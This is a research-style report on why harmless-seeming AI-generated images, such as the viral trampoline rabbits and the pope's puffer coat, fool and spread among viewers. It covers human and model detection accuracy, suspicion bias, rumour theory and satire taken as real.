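# Harmless-Seeming AI Images: Why They Spread and What They Do to Trust in Real Pictures

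## What these images are and how trust in pictures is measured

A synthetic image is a picture or video that a generative AI model has made or substantially altered. An authentic image is a photograph or recording of something that happened in front of a camera. Much of the public argument concerns the use of synthetic images for fraud, abuse and propaganda, but many of the synthetic images people send one another have no such purpose. They show animals doing charming things, famous people in unlikely clothes, or scenery that looks slightly too perfect, and believing they are real appears to harm no one. Researchers disagree about whether such pictures weaken trust in authentic ones, partly because "trust" can mean several things, each of which has to be measured differently.

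The best-known recent example is a video, posted by a TikTok account on 27 July 2025, that looked like night footage from a home security camera and showed rabbits bouncing on a garden trampoline. The caption began "Just checked the home security cam". Within four days the clip had over 200 million views, according to PetaPixel's *People Are Falling for an AI Video of Bunnies Bouncing* (2025). Fact-checkers at Lead Stories traced it to an AI model in *FAKE Viral Security Camera Video Shows Bunnies Hopping On a Trampoline* (2025), citing one rabbit that vanishes partway through and another that changes shape. A similar video of a bear on a trampoline had fooled people shortly before. An older case is the 2023 picture of Pope Francis in a puffer coat, which many people took for a real photograph.

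A harmless-seeming fake is a synthetic image that people share as if it were real, or without stating its origin, and that appears to harm nobody even if it is believed. The bouncing rabbits seem harmless mainly because nobody votes, spends money or evacuates a building because of them. The content is also pleasant or funny, which gives viewers little reason to check it, and it has no obvious victim. The pope is a harder case because he was a real man who had not agreed to the picture, though being shown in a coat hardly disgraces him.

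This report calls these images "harmless-seeming" because several people have suggested ways they could do harm. Maryland's state government warns in its guide *Is That Real?* that fake animal videos could do long-term damage to wildlife and to how people treat it. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, a study of everyday AI video, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that mistaking an ordinary AI-generated scene for real footage can distort a person's idea of what exists and what has happened, and that sharing the clip passes the distortion on. 404 Media's *AI Bunnies on Trampoline Causing Crisis of Confidence on TikTok* reported a more personal worry, that people who fell for the rabbit video would fall for scams too. These harms are conjectures, and none of the three sources measured them.

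Three related kinds of picture fall outside the definition. Satire with a clear notice is not meant to be believed. A real photograph with a false caption deceives through its words, so skill at spotting AI images does not help against it. Deepfakes made to injure someone have a victim from the start. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators, cites the Canadian privacy commissioner's finding that sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok violated the consent rights of the people in them. An image's category depends more on how it is posted than on the file itself. Cropping the notice off a satirical image turns it into a harmless-seeming fake, and adding a request for donations turns it into a fraud.

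The definition also overlaps only partly with "AI slop", the mass-produced, low-effort AI content that people post for attention or money. A single carefully made picture can be a harmless-seeming fake without being slop. Slop can also annoy people it doesn't fool. *AI slop is ruining all of our favorite places to scroll* (Axios, 2025) reported hobbyists' complaints that it was spoiling their gardening forums and knitting groups.

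Making such images takes no training. A user describes the scene in ordinary language and then asks for changes, and the software can fix one part of the image without changing the rest. Some generators run as cheap online services. Others, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, are free to download, and Wu and colleagues point out that a copy on a private computer operates outside any company's moderation. Because each attempt costs little, a maker can produce dozens and post the one that looks most real.

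### How well people tell them from photographs

Recent tests of how well people can tell AI images from photographs disagree by some thirty percentage points. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed one week of play, in August 2024, of an online game called "Real or Not". About 12,500 players made some 287,000 judgements on pictures drawn at random from 350 photographs and around 700 synthetic images. They were right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did best with pictures of people and worst with natural and urban landscapes. Only three images fooled more than four in five players, and all three were authentic photographs. The hardest showed American troops with a helicopter in Afghanistan, and only 12.6% of answers called it real. Its light and colours resemble the polished look that people associate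 with AI.

Participants did worse still in a web experiment from December 2025. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people tried to tell photographs of men and women from pictures made with the generator Midjourney, and they were right 54% of the time on average. Pavão had run each prompt several times and kept the most convincing result, so the figure describes hard cases. This selection is defensible, since people who post synthetic images select too. The test was small, with 120 images, and participants came largely through the researcher's own networks.

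At the high end, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found 85% accuracy among 1,664 adults who judged faces from two mid-2025 generators. A test by researchers at Northwestern University and Utrecht University falls in between. More than 50,000 people took it, scoring 76% on synthetic images and 74% on photographs, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025). The team had chosen the 450 most photorealistic of 3,000 synthetic images, and people did much better when the team repeated the experiment with an uncurated batch.

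So the choice of images explains much of the spread in scores. In the same test, people caught 72% of synthetic images when they saw them for one second and 80% when they had ten. People scrolling on a phone rarely study an image for ten seconds, and nobody is asking them whether it is real, which suggests that they do worse than any of these scores. On the portraits, accuracy fell with age, from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among people in their sixties.

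Newer image generators do not always make still faces that are harder to spot. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people before giving them any training. Those shown single faces made through GPT-5 in 2025 were right 75% to 82% of the time, compared with 57% to 58% for those shown faces from StyleGAN2, a system from 2020. The newer faces had an idealised, overly polished style that gave them away.

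Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, five-second silent videos of people speaking. The volunteers mistook half of the synthetic clips, which came from seven recent generators, for real ones. When one of the generators started from the first frame of a real video, viewers could not tell its clips from genuine videos, calling 25% of its clips and 24% of the genuine videos fake.

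In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 AI models the same portraits that human participants had judged. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, against 88.5% for adults in their twenties.

### Two ways for trust to fall

An accuracy score doesn't show how often people mistake real pictures for fakes, which is central to the question of trust. Suppose Anna and Ben each look at 100 pictures, 50 real and 50 AI-generated, and label each one real or fake. Anna correctly labels 30 of the fakes and 40 of the real pictures, while Ben correctly labels 40 of the fakes and 30 of the real pictures. Both are right 70 times out of 100, but Ben has rejected 20 real pictures and Anna only 10.

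Another viewer, Carla, calls 30 of the fakes fake and 30 of the real pictures real. She scores 60% and rejects 20 real pictures, as many as Ben. A researcher who counted only rejected real pictures would class Ben and Carla as the same kind of viewer. But Carla has trouble telling real pictures from fakes. Ben tells them apart as well as Anna does, but he calls pictures fake more readily.

The ability to tell authentic images from synthetic ones is discernment. The tendency to answer "fake" whatever the image is suspicion bias. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates them with two numbers. Let H be the share of fakes that a viewer calls fake, and F the share of authentic images that the viewer wrongly calls fake. Then

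d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher shares become positive and lower ones negative. The first number, d′, measures discernment, and it is zero for someone who guesses. The second, c, measures the lean: below zero the viewer favours "fake", above zero "real". Anna and Ben both have a d′ of 1.09, and their values of c are +0.29 and −0.29. Carla has a d′ of 0.51 and a c of exactly zero.

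*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course in which analysts studied 50 synthetic images and only 7 real ones. Such a course might simply have taught them to say "AI" more often, which alone could have raised their score. But their sensitivity (d′) rose clearly, by 0.36, while their response bias (c) shifted only slightly, possibly by chance, so they had mostly become better at telling synthetic images from real ones.

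A strong bias toward calling pictures fake can also lower overall accuracy, even when a viewer catches most fakes. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96% of the synthetic portraits but accepted only 32% of the real photographs as real. Its overall score was 64%, slightly below that of people in their sixties.

People do not consistently lean towards judging footage as real or AI-generated. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, had 87 people judge film, history and nature clips and concluded that viewers generally assume a synthetic origin. Their averages do not support this. Participants accepted 64% of the real clips and identified about 57% of the synthetic ones, a slight lean towards "real". The conclusion does hold for nature footage, where viewers called about half of the authentic clips AI. This is worrying because animals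 and scenery are common subjects of harmless-seeming fakes.

Suspicion is plainer on the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, where members judge together whether pictures and clips are real. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, checked 285 of their verdicts against answers the posters had supplied. The forum was right 72% of the time, but it called 55 real items AI and only 24 AI items real. People who join a forum for catching fakes are presumably warier than most.

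| Test | Material | Authentic images judged real | Synthetic images judged AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Portraits | 86% | 85% |
| Kellogg Insight | Photorealistic stills | 74% | 76% |
| Pavão | Hand-picked pictures of people | 56% | 52% |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday video scenes | 63% | 62% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature video | 64% | 57% |
| Shykula and colleagues | People speaking on video | 76% | 53% |
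| Elmas | Posts on r/RealOrAI | 67% | 80% |

Most of these detection tests show equal numbers of real and fake images, but a social media feed may have a different mix. That mix determines whether leaning toward "real" or "fake" is a mistake. If 10 pictures in 100 are synthetic, Anna, who leans toward "real", will judge 78 correctly, and Ben, who leans toward "fake", will judge 62 correctly. If 90 are synthetic, Anna will get 62 right and Ben 78. Ben's suspicion therefore makes him more accurate than Anna only when most pictures are synthetic, and a detection test doesn't measure how much of his feed is.

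Terms also vary between studies. A "false alarm" in the tests above means doubting something true, but studies of false news often treat true claims as the signal, so in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* it means believing something false. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* uses "skepticism bias" for a closely related idea, the tendency to be better at rating false news as inaccurate than at rating true news as accurate.

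All of this concerns trust in a single image. People also have a general attitude to photographs and video, which researchers usually measure by asking about it. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), for instance, asked participants which answer they would favour when they could not decide whether a picture was real. Trust in news organisations is separate, because it depends on a publisher and its record, and it could even rise as pictures without a known source become more doubtful. Someone who now disbelieves every clip of a garden animal may still accept a news agency's photograph of a flood. She would count as distrustful in a survey about "what you see online" but not in a test built from agency photographs.

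## Why people pass on pictures that do not matter

Deciding whether a picture is real is separate from deciding to send it to a friend, and detection tests cover only the first. The best-known theory of why people pass on unverified claims does not explain why anyone would forward a clip of rabbits on a trampoline, which millions of people watched. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, American psychologists who studied rumours during the Second World War, held that a rumour spreads when its subject is important to people and the facts about it are unclear, but rabbits in a stranger's garden are important to almost nobody.

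A rumour is an unverified claim that people pass on, and it may turn out to be true. When someone posts a picture without saying where it came from, viewers tend to take it as a claim that a camera recorded the scene. Research on rumour may therefore help explain why people share such pictures, although most of it concerns wars, disasters and workplaces.

### The basic law of rumour

Allport and Postman set out their idea in a 1945 paper, which Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. Their 1947 book turned it into a formula, the "basic law of rumour":

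R ~ i × a

R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. Their leading example was the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The attack affected every American, and wartime censorship left its extent unclear, so people told one another that the fleet was gone and that the government was hiding the losses. In February 1942, 68% of about 200 students believed that the losses were greater than officially reported. President Roosevelt then denied the rumours in a broadcast, and about 44% of students who knew of the speech believed them.

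The formula multiplies importance by ambiguity, so if either is zero, there is no rumour. *A Model to Measure the Spread Power of Rumors* (Jahanbakhsh-Nagadeh, Feizi-Derakhshi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each. Nobody spreads rumours about who will win an election once officials have announced the result, because the outcome is no longer in doubt. People with no money in the bank ignore talk about changes in bank interest, because it doesn't matter to them.

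The rabbit clip is highly ambiguous, but its importance is close to zero, so the product is too. A dull photograph that is certainly true, such as a town council's picture of a repainted bus shelter, scores close to zero on both importance and ambiguity. The law therefore gives both pictures a score near zero, and it can't explain why millions of people saw the rabbits and nobody would forward the bus shelter.

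There is decent evidence that importance affects how ordinary rumours spread. In his encyclopedia entry *Rumor* (1968), the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani describes a study of a housing project where residents were saying that a woman who wanted to start a nursery school was a communist. Of the residents with children aged one to five, 62% had heard the rumour, compared with 28% of the others. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumour in a girls' school after the principal had abruptly removed four pupils from class. Pupils passed it on far more when the matter was important to them.

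The claim that importance and ambiguity multiply has much less support. Shibutani thought the formula had the right variables, but wrote that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship. Jahanbakhsh-Nagadeh and colleagues tried to calculate the product from the wording of Persian posts on Twitter and Telegram, using 28 features to stand for importance and 14 for ambiguity. They tested whether this score helped to separate false rumours from true ones, not whether it predicted how far people passed them on.

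If a defender of the law stretched "importance" to cover anything that holds people's interest, rabbits would qualify only because people had passed them on, and the law would no longer predict anything.

In 1953 Chorus proposed a third factor, the critical sense of the people who hear the rumour. *Eight-Element Communication Model for Internet Health Rumors* gives his version as importance times ambiguity times the public's critical ability. Read literally, this would mean that more critical people spread more rumours, so the third term has to stand for a lack of critical sense. Donovan (2007), in *How Idle is Idle Talk?*, a history of rumour research, adds that Chorus expected sceptics to make a rumour more accurate by checking it as they passed it on, rather than stop it. Chorus's factor fits the rabbits, which few viewers had reason to check, but it doesn't fix the formula, because multiplying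 by a third number still leaves a product near zero.

Allport and Postman believed that rumours circulate mainly because they explain and relieve emotional tension. In a footnote to the 1945 paper, they made an exception for gossip that fills a lull in conversation, but they thought such cases were relatively few. Pleasant rumours were rare in their material. Of 1,000 rumours collected in the United States in 1942, 66% expressed hostility to some group, 25% expressed fear and 2% expressed a wish.

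### Rumour as coping and as company

Later researchers paid more attention to the people who spread rumours. Ralph Rosnow, a social psychologist, argued that the law ignored emotion. He thought people pass on rumours to cope with anxiety and uncertainty, and that they prefer rumours they find credible, though very anxious people check less. Walker and Beckerle (1987), in *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, tested the claim about anxiety on 24 students who were waiting to retake an examination orally. Half of them watched a classmate fail, and the other half went over easy sample questions. The students who had seen the failure repeated rumours more eagerly. The experiment was tiny, but it created anxiety instead of asking people about it.

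Rosnow's theory accounts for alarming fakes better than for charming ones. The rabbit footage was credible, since many people own security cameras and rabbits do get into gardens, but nobody was anxious about it.

The psychologists Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia describe rumour as a group's attempt to work out what is going on. In *Problem Solving in Social Interactions on the Internet*, they followed fourteen rumours through online discussion groups and found people sharing information and interpreting it together. By their definition, a rumour must help people make sense of an unclear situation or manage a threat. In *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (2007), they accept that passing on a rumour can also entertain people or strengthen a friendship, but they treat these functions as secondary.

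By that definition the rabbit clip is hardly a rumour. It is closer to gossip, which DiFonzo and Bordia say brings people together partly through shared amusement, and to urban legends, which are stories of unusual, funny or horrible events that people tell as things that did or may have happened. But it doesn't fit either category well, because gossip is about individuals' private lives and an urban legend usually has a moral.

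Viewers could still try to work out together whether the footage was real, and the existence of forums such as r/RealOrAI suggests that many people enjoy the question. Donovan argues that people often create the ambiguity they then discuss. In the internet groups she studied, people who liked a story about an attempted kidnapping would insist that nobody could know whether it was true. A poster who doesn't mention that an AI model made a clip creates ambiguity in a similar way. Donovan's example of an idle rumour is the 1969 story that Paul McCartney had died and a double had replaced him. This supposedly terrible news caused very little grief or fear, and people seemed to enjoy arguing about it.

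In 2006, Bernard Guerin and Yoshihiko Miyazaki reversed the usual order of motives. They suggested that people tell rumours and urban legends mainly to hold a listener's attention, which strengthens the relationship, and only secondarily to inform or reassure. On this account, triviality is an advantage. A clip of rabbits gives a friend something to react to and requires almost nothing in return, while the picture of the bus shelter usually gives them nothing to react to.

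If this is right, the sender doesn't have to believe the claim. Shibutani already noticed that when people are bored and don't urgently need accurate information, they pass on reports for entertainment without believing them. *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society* describes how a person can report a claim without vouching for it. A repost button makes that even easier, since the sender need not add a word. Guerin and Miyazaki's theory explains why people want something light to send, but not why they choose one light thing over another.

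### Emotion, arousal and claims that would be remarkable if true

Three lines of experimental research examine why people choose to pass things on. In 2001, Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg proposed that stories compete to be retold, and that those which provoke strong emotion survive whether or not they are true. They called this emotional selection and tested it on urban legends. They focused on disgust because psychologists had already described its causes in detail.

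The researchers ran three studies. In one, people were more willing to pass on legends that disgusted them more, even after the researchers allowed for how true the legends seemed. In another, the researchers wrote three versions of each legend. For example, a man notices a dead rat in his drink before he takes a sip, halfway through, or after swallowing something lumpy. People preferred to pass on the most disgusting version. In the remaining study, the researchers found that legends with more disgusting elements appeared on more urban-legend websites.

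The experiment with three versions is the strongest evidence, because the plot stayed the same while the disgust changed. It suggests that people would forward the most delightful of several rabbit clips, and that nobody would forward the bus shelter, which provokes no feeling. But this applies a finding about disgust to delight, which Heath, Bell and Sternberg did not test.

Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman studied a wider range of emotions in 2012. They collected almost 7,000 articles that the *New York Times* published over three months and recorded which ones made the newspaper's most-emailed list. About a fifth did. Readers rated the emotions that a sample of the articles produced. The analysis also controlled for prominence, such as time on the home page, because people can't email an article they never see.

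Positive articles did better than negative ones overall, but arousal, meaning how physically stirred up a person feels, mattered more. Awe, anger and anxiety are high in arousal, and sadness is low. A one-standard-deviation rise in awe increased an article's odds of making the list by about 30%, and the same rise in anger by about 34%. More sadness reduced the odds by about 16%. In laboratory follow-ups, people were also more willing to share a funnier version of a story about an advertising campaign.

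News articles differ in many ways besides the emotion they cause, so Berger ran a simpler test of arousal in an experiment published in 2011. Some students jogged on the spot for a minute and others sat still. They all then read a neutral article, which they could email to anyone they liked. Seventy-five percent of the joggers emailed it, compared with 33 percent of those who sat still. Only 40 students took part, but they all read the same article, so its content can't explain the difference.

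If arousal drives sharing, a picture of rabbits asleep on a trampoline should be shared less than one of rabbits bouncing on it, even if both are equally charming. The photograph of the bus shelter should hardly be shared at all. It could do better if it were useful, for instance by showing that the stop had moved, since Berger and Milkman found that practical articles were also more likely to make the most-emailed list.

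In 2022, Sacha Altay, Emma de Araujo and Hugo Mercier studied why people share news that they suspect is false. In three experiments, 904 participants rated how accurate true and false news items were, how interesting each would be if it were true, and how likely they were to share it. They were more willing to share items that they thought were accurate or that would be more interesting if true. They rated the false items as less accurate but more interesting if true. Overall, they still preferred to share true news, so interest only partly offset their doubts about accuracy.

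A small calculation shows how this could favour the rabbits. Suppose a viewer thinks the footage has a 40% chance of being real and would rate it 9 out of 10 for interest if it were. Multiplying the two gives 3.6. The bus shelter is certainly real but rates 1 for interest, so it gets 1. A clip of a dragon on a trampoline would rate 10 if it were real, but it has no chance of being real, so it gets 0. The experiments found only that both ratings went with willingness to share, not that people multiply them. Still, the example suggests why successful fakes are often only mildly implausible.

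If people share a clip because it would be remarkable if true, learning that an AI model made it should remove much of their reason to share it. Emotional selection and arousal don't obviously predict that the clip will lose its appeal, provided it is still as funny or as lovely. The appeal of footage that might be real may be why the maker of the rabbit clip imitated a security camera and wrote a caption about checking one.

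People also have a reason to avoid sharing fakes. In separate experiments with more than 3,600 participants, Altay, Anne-Sophie Hacquin and Mercier found that a source lost more trust by sharing one false story among several true ones than it gained by sharing one true story among several false ones. The loss of trust is probably smaller for a fake clip of rabbits, because a friend who is fooled by it loses nothing.

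### The shark on the flooded highway

People were sharing pictures of this kind long before image generators existed. One shows a shark swimming along a flooded road, apparently photographed from a car. Somebody made it by pasting in the shark from Thomas Peschak's photograph of a great white following a kayak off South Africa. People shared it as a picture from Puerto Rico after Hurricane Irene in 2011, from Houston during Hurricane Harvey in 2017, and from North Carolina during Hurricane Florence in 2018.

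The old law of rumour, based on importance and ambiguity, explains when these pictures spread. *Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023) still uses both factors to assess rumours during crises, and adds others such as novelty, emotional tone and a person's position in a social network. During a hurricane, people urgently want news of the flooding and have little of it, so any picture of a flooded street gets their attention. Once the water goes down, the same picture interests them much less.

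But most people who forwarded the shark picture were not deciding whether to wade down that road. They found it exciting, a little frightening and remarkable if true, as the newer theories predict. It was also just believable enough. During Hurricane Ian in 2022, a Florida resident took genuine footage of a large fish, probably a young shark, swimming in a flooded back yard.

The shark picture also spread like an urban legend. DiFonzo and Bordia note that legends reappear in new places with updated details. They mention a story, told during several wars, about a captive soldier who hid a message behind the stamp on a letter. People likewise gave the shark a new location with each new storm.

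Allport and Postman had one person describe a picture to another, who repeated the description to a third, and so on. After five or six tellings, about 70% of the details were gone. Tellers kept striking details and often moved past events into the present. A forwarded image, by contrast, keeps all its details, so people change the story through the caption. They can replace "Puerto Rico" with "Houston" and "right now" without changing the picture of the shark.

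### What image generators add

The fake shark picture was easier to expose than newer fakes because it was the same every time. Anyone who remembered it from the last storm could recognise it, and fact-checkers could point to the original photograph. Today somebody can generate a new shark in a new street for every flood, so there is no earlier copy to find.

Generators also speed up emotional selection. Heath, Bell and Sternberg had to write their three versions of each legend by hand. A person with an image generator can post twenty versions of a scene, see which one people react to, and make twenty more like it. They don't need a theory of arousal or even much taste, because they can copy whatever gets a reaction. The rabbit clip reused the trampoline idea from the earlier bear video with a different animal.

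Sceptical listeners can help to remove details that make no sense from a spoken rumour. Shibutani describes a study of American soldiers in the South Pacific whose reports often became more accurate as they spread, because the men checked them and dropped whatever officials denied. A viewer who comments that a rabbit vanishes partway through an AI clip cannot remove the error from the copies other people are forwarding, but the clip's maker can read the comment and look for that error before posting the next one. Viewers' scepticism may therefore make later fakes more convincing. This is an inference from how the two processes work, and it would need testing.

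### Limits of these theories

Almost all of this research used text rather than images. Participants rated news items in Altay, de Araujo and Mercier's study and written stories in Heath, Bell and Sternberg's. Someone watching a clip of a rabbit on a trampoline can see that it is charming without being told, as a reader would have to be. That could make emotion more powerful or make people readier to believe the scene, and studies of text cannot separate the two effects.

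Many of the studies also measured what people said they would share. That is easy to say in a questionnaire, where no friend will receive the story. Berger and Milkman avoided this problem by using records of actual emails, but emailing a *New York Times* article in 2008 was a more deliberate act than tapping a button under a video. They found that positive articles were emailed more often, but this may not hold on every platform, since the sample came from one newspaper and its readers.

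The evidence for the older theories, by contrast, comes from people who cared a great deal, such as residents worried about their children's nursery school or students about to take an exam. These theories explain well why people repeat bad news, but they were never meant to explain why a person with nothing at stake sends a friend a video of rabbits.

Recommendation software shows many clips to people whose friends never sent them, so the rabbit clip's 200 million views do not mean that people chose to pass it on 200 million times. Rumour research studies those choices, so it can explain only part of a clip's reach.

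A count of shares includes people who shared a picture for different reasons. The man whose 2017 post of the Houston shark spread around the world later said he had known the picture was fake and had expected his followers to laugh. Some of the people who passed it on were probably worried about Houston.

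## How jokes come to be taken as real

The man who posted the Houston shark picture was joking, but people who saw it elsewhere could not have known that. A repost copies the picture without the forum or familiar account that may have been the only sign of a joke. The March 2023 image of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat is a well-documented example, because reporters and fact-checkers traced it to its maker.

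### The pope's coat

Pablo Xavier, a 31-year-old construction worker from the Chicago area, made the picture with Midjourney. He had the idea while on hallucinogenic mushrooms and thought it would be funny to see the pope in a funny jacket, according to TheWrap's *Creator of Viral Pope Photo in Puffer Jacket Was Tripping on Mushrooms*. He posted his work in a Facebook group called AI Art Universe and then on r/midjourney, a Reddit forum where people share what they have made with the program. The Reddit post contained four views of the pope and was titled "The Pope Drip" ("drip" is slang for stylish clothes). It went up on Friday 24 March, according to KING 5's *Image of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat*.

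The post's title didn't mention AI, but it didn't need to on a forum where people went to look at Midjourney pictures. Then Leonardo Alpuche, a content creator in Mexico, tweeted one of the four pictures as a joke without saying where it came from. He told the art magazine Hyperallergic, for *AI-Generated "Dope Francis" Fools the Internet*, that he had found it funny and had noticed that nobody had put it on Twitter yet.

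The joke changed when the image reached Twitter without the forum around it. Reddit users had enjoyed it as a made-up picture, but many people on Twitter were enjoying the pope's taste in clothes, which made sense only if he had worn them. On 25 March another user posted the image with the caption "The boys in Brooklyn could only hope for this level of drip". The caption is funny whether or not its author believed the coat was real, so it didn't help readers tell whether the image was real. By 29 March more than 20 million people had seen the image, according to Firstpost's *Showstopper* (2023), although figures like this usually count views, not separate people.

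Corrections came quickly, but most reposted copies had no warning, as a law student's post on a class blog, Allard School of Law's *Masses deceived by Flawless AI-generated image of Pope Francis in Puffy Coat* (2023), pointed out on 28 March. The fact-checking site Snopes had declared the picture fake on Sunday 26 March, two days after the Reddit post, as HuffPost reported. Twitter users also wrote a Community Note identifying the image as AI-generated and naming Midjourney. Such notes appear under a post once enough other users rate them helpful. The Vatican's photographic service confirmed to AFP on 28 March that the picture was fake.

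Nobody knows how many people believed the image of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket was real. Alpuche had the impression that everyone did. Nearly half of the 240,000 people who answered a poll by the science influencer Hank Green said it had fooled them, according to Mahadevan (2023), but people chose whether to answer, and some may have been reluctant to admit it. Snopes noted that many viewers had suspected a fake from the start, and Full Fact's *Viral pictures of Pope Francis wearing puffer jacket are AI-generated* found that many posts sharing it made clear that it was not a real photograph. Even Alex Mahadevan, who directs MediaWise, a programme that teaches people to spot misinformation, told his wife about the pope's coat before he learned the image was fake.

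The image of the pope in his coat would not have been hard to check. The Associated Press, which regularly photographs him, had no public pictures of him from 24 March, and when he appeared at the Vatican the next day he was walking with a cane, which the image lacks. Mahadevan says a harmless picture gives people no reason to zoom in. He adds that political opponents correct a misleading post about a politician within minutes, but the picture of the pope had no opposing side to correct it.

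Mike Caulfield, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, offered a different explanation in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethics of Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Public Figures*. Fake pictures of police arresting Donald Trump had spread a few days before the picture of the pope in a coat. Viewers had reason to doubt the arrest pictures because every news site would have covered a real arrest. People don't expect news sites to cover a pope's coat, so the lack of coverage wasn't evidence that the picture was fake. Viewers could only ask whether a pope might wear such a coat, and most had no idea. The same reasoning applies to rabbits on a trampoline.

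The comparison with the Trump pictures does not cleanly test either explanation, because those pictures were also less realistic. They fooled some people too. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, had said in his posts that he made them with AI, but an Instagram account that shared some of them as genuine got more than 79,000 likes.

People who believed the pope picture was real cited it as proof of the Catholic Church's lavish spending. Xavier, who was raised Catholic, had not intended this and said he felt terrible about it. A viewer who later learned that the coat was fake might discard the picture as evidence without reconsidering the opinion it had supported.

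People may take a joke video as real even on an app where every video is AI-made. Some users of Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-made video, forgot that the videos they were watching were synthetic. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes one comment that reads, "Then I realized it was AI." Other users asked why the videos didn't carry the app's name.

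### How real the picture has to look

Alpuche's tweet could mislead people only because the picture passed for a photograph. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025), published in November 2025, tested how much realism matters. The researchers took 20 photograph-like AI images from r/midjourney, the forum where the pope image had appeared, and wrote a false news headline to fit each one, roughly as a careless reposter does. They mixed these with 20 true headlines and their real photographs. The headlines covered animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena and avoided politics and health, so the material resembles harmless-seeming fakes more closely than the material in most misinformation research does.

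The 212 American participants rated how realistic and how surprising each image was on a scale from 0 to 10, then saw its headline and rated how strongly the image supported it. In a later round, they rated how much they believed each headline. Each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 of a point more belief in a false headline, and each extra point of support with 0.29. How surprising the image was made no difference to belief, so a picture can be striking enough to share without becoming less believable.

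Guo, Zhong and Hu relied on participants' own ratings of realism instead of varying it directly, and an ordinary scene may both look more realistic and make its headline easier to believe. Separating these effects would require showing the same scene in a rough version and a polished one. Belief was moderate, averaging 4.1 for the false headlines and 4.8 for the true ones. After participants read that the false headlines were false, their average belief in them fell to 2.1, and it fell about as far for convincing pictures as for unconvincing ones. This suggests corrections can work when they reach people, but most copies of the pope picture came without one.

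### Satire that people took as news

Written jokes were losing their context long before Midjourney existed. In October 2016, the website WTOE 5 News published a story saying Pope Francis had endorsed Trump for president. The site described its content as satire on its "about" page, which people who saw the headline on Facebook had no reason to visit. BuzzFeed News found that no other election story, real or fake, got more engagement on Facebook in the last three months of the campaign, as Sanders (2025) recalls in PolitiFact.

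Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen, communication researchers at Ohio State University, measured how often people take jokes as real. Every two weeks for six months in 2019, they picked ten of the most shared false political stories and asked a panel of over 800 Americans whether the claims were true. Many of the stories came from satirical sites. Eight of 23 false claims from the Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site, were each called "definitely true" by at least 15% of Republicans, according to Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real*. Democrats more often believed the Onion, and almost one in eight was certain that the White House adviser Kellyanne Conway had questioned the value of the rule of law.

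In *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, Poulsen, Bond and Garrett (2023) later analyzed 120 false claims from the same surveys, 48 of them based on satire. They found that people believed the satirical claims less often than the others. Absurdity probably helps readers reject such claims, since few will accept that a president punched a baby. But satire works by exaggerating, and readers have to know what is normal to notice the exaggeration. Written satire also lacks the audience laughter that marks a joke on television. The picture of the pope came with no laughter and hardly any exaggeration, and many viewers didn't know how popes dress in cold weather.

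The researchers asked participants about the bare claims without showing them the satirical articles. This is realistic, because many people hear such claims second-hand, without the joke. But it also means that the researchers can't tell where a belief came from. A Democrat who was certain the claim about Conway was true may never have seen the Onion's story and may simply have thought the claim sounded like her. Including a few invented claims that nobody had published would have shown how many people say "definitely true" to anything that suits their politics.

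Sorting images into jokes and deceptions is also difficult. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation* (2025) sorted its image collection using the boxes that Community Notes writers tick when they describe a post. A post with AI keywords counted as misinformation if the writer had ticked at least one misinformation box and neither of the two satire boxes, and as humour if the writer had ticked either satire box. One satire box is for satire that misleads people and the other is for satire that is clearly satire, so a joke that fooled thousands goes into the same group as a joke that fooled nobody. The collection may be useful for teaching software to recognise a joker's intention, but it doesn't record whether viewers understood the joke.

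### Jokes that people discount

A joke can also influence people who recognise it as a joke. In 2007 Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne studied students' reactions to comedy routines about social issues. Students who found a routine funnier liked the comedian more and argued less with its implied message. They were also readier to dismiss it as "just a joke" that had no bearing on their opinions, which limited its influence at first. The researchers found some evidence that the influence grew over the following week.

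Psychologists call such a delayed gain the sleeper effect. People hear a message along with a reason to discount it, such as an unreliable source. The reason makes the message less persuasive at first, but people forget it faster than the message, or stop connecting the two, so they end up more persuaded later than they were at the start. Kumkale and Albarracín, in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available experiments and found that this happens only when both the message and the reason to discount it make a strong impression at first. The effect is larger when people are able and willing to think about the message, and when the reason to discount it comes after the message.

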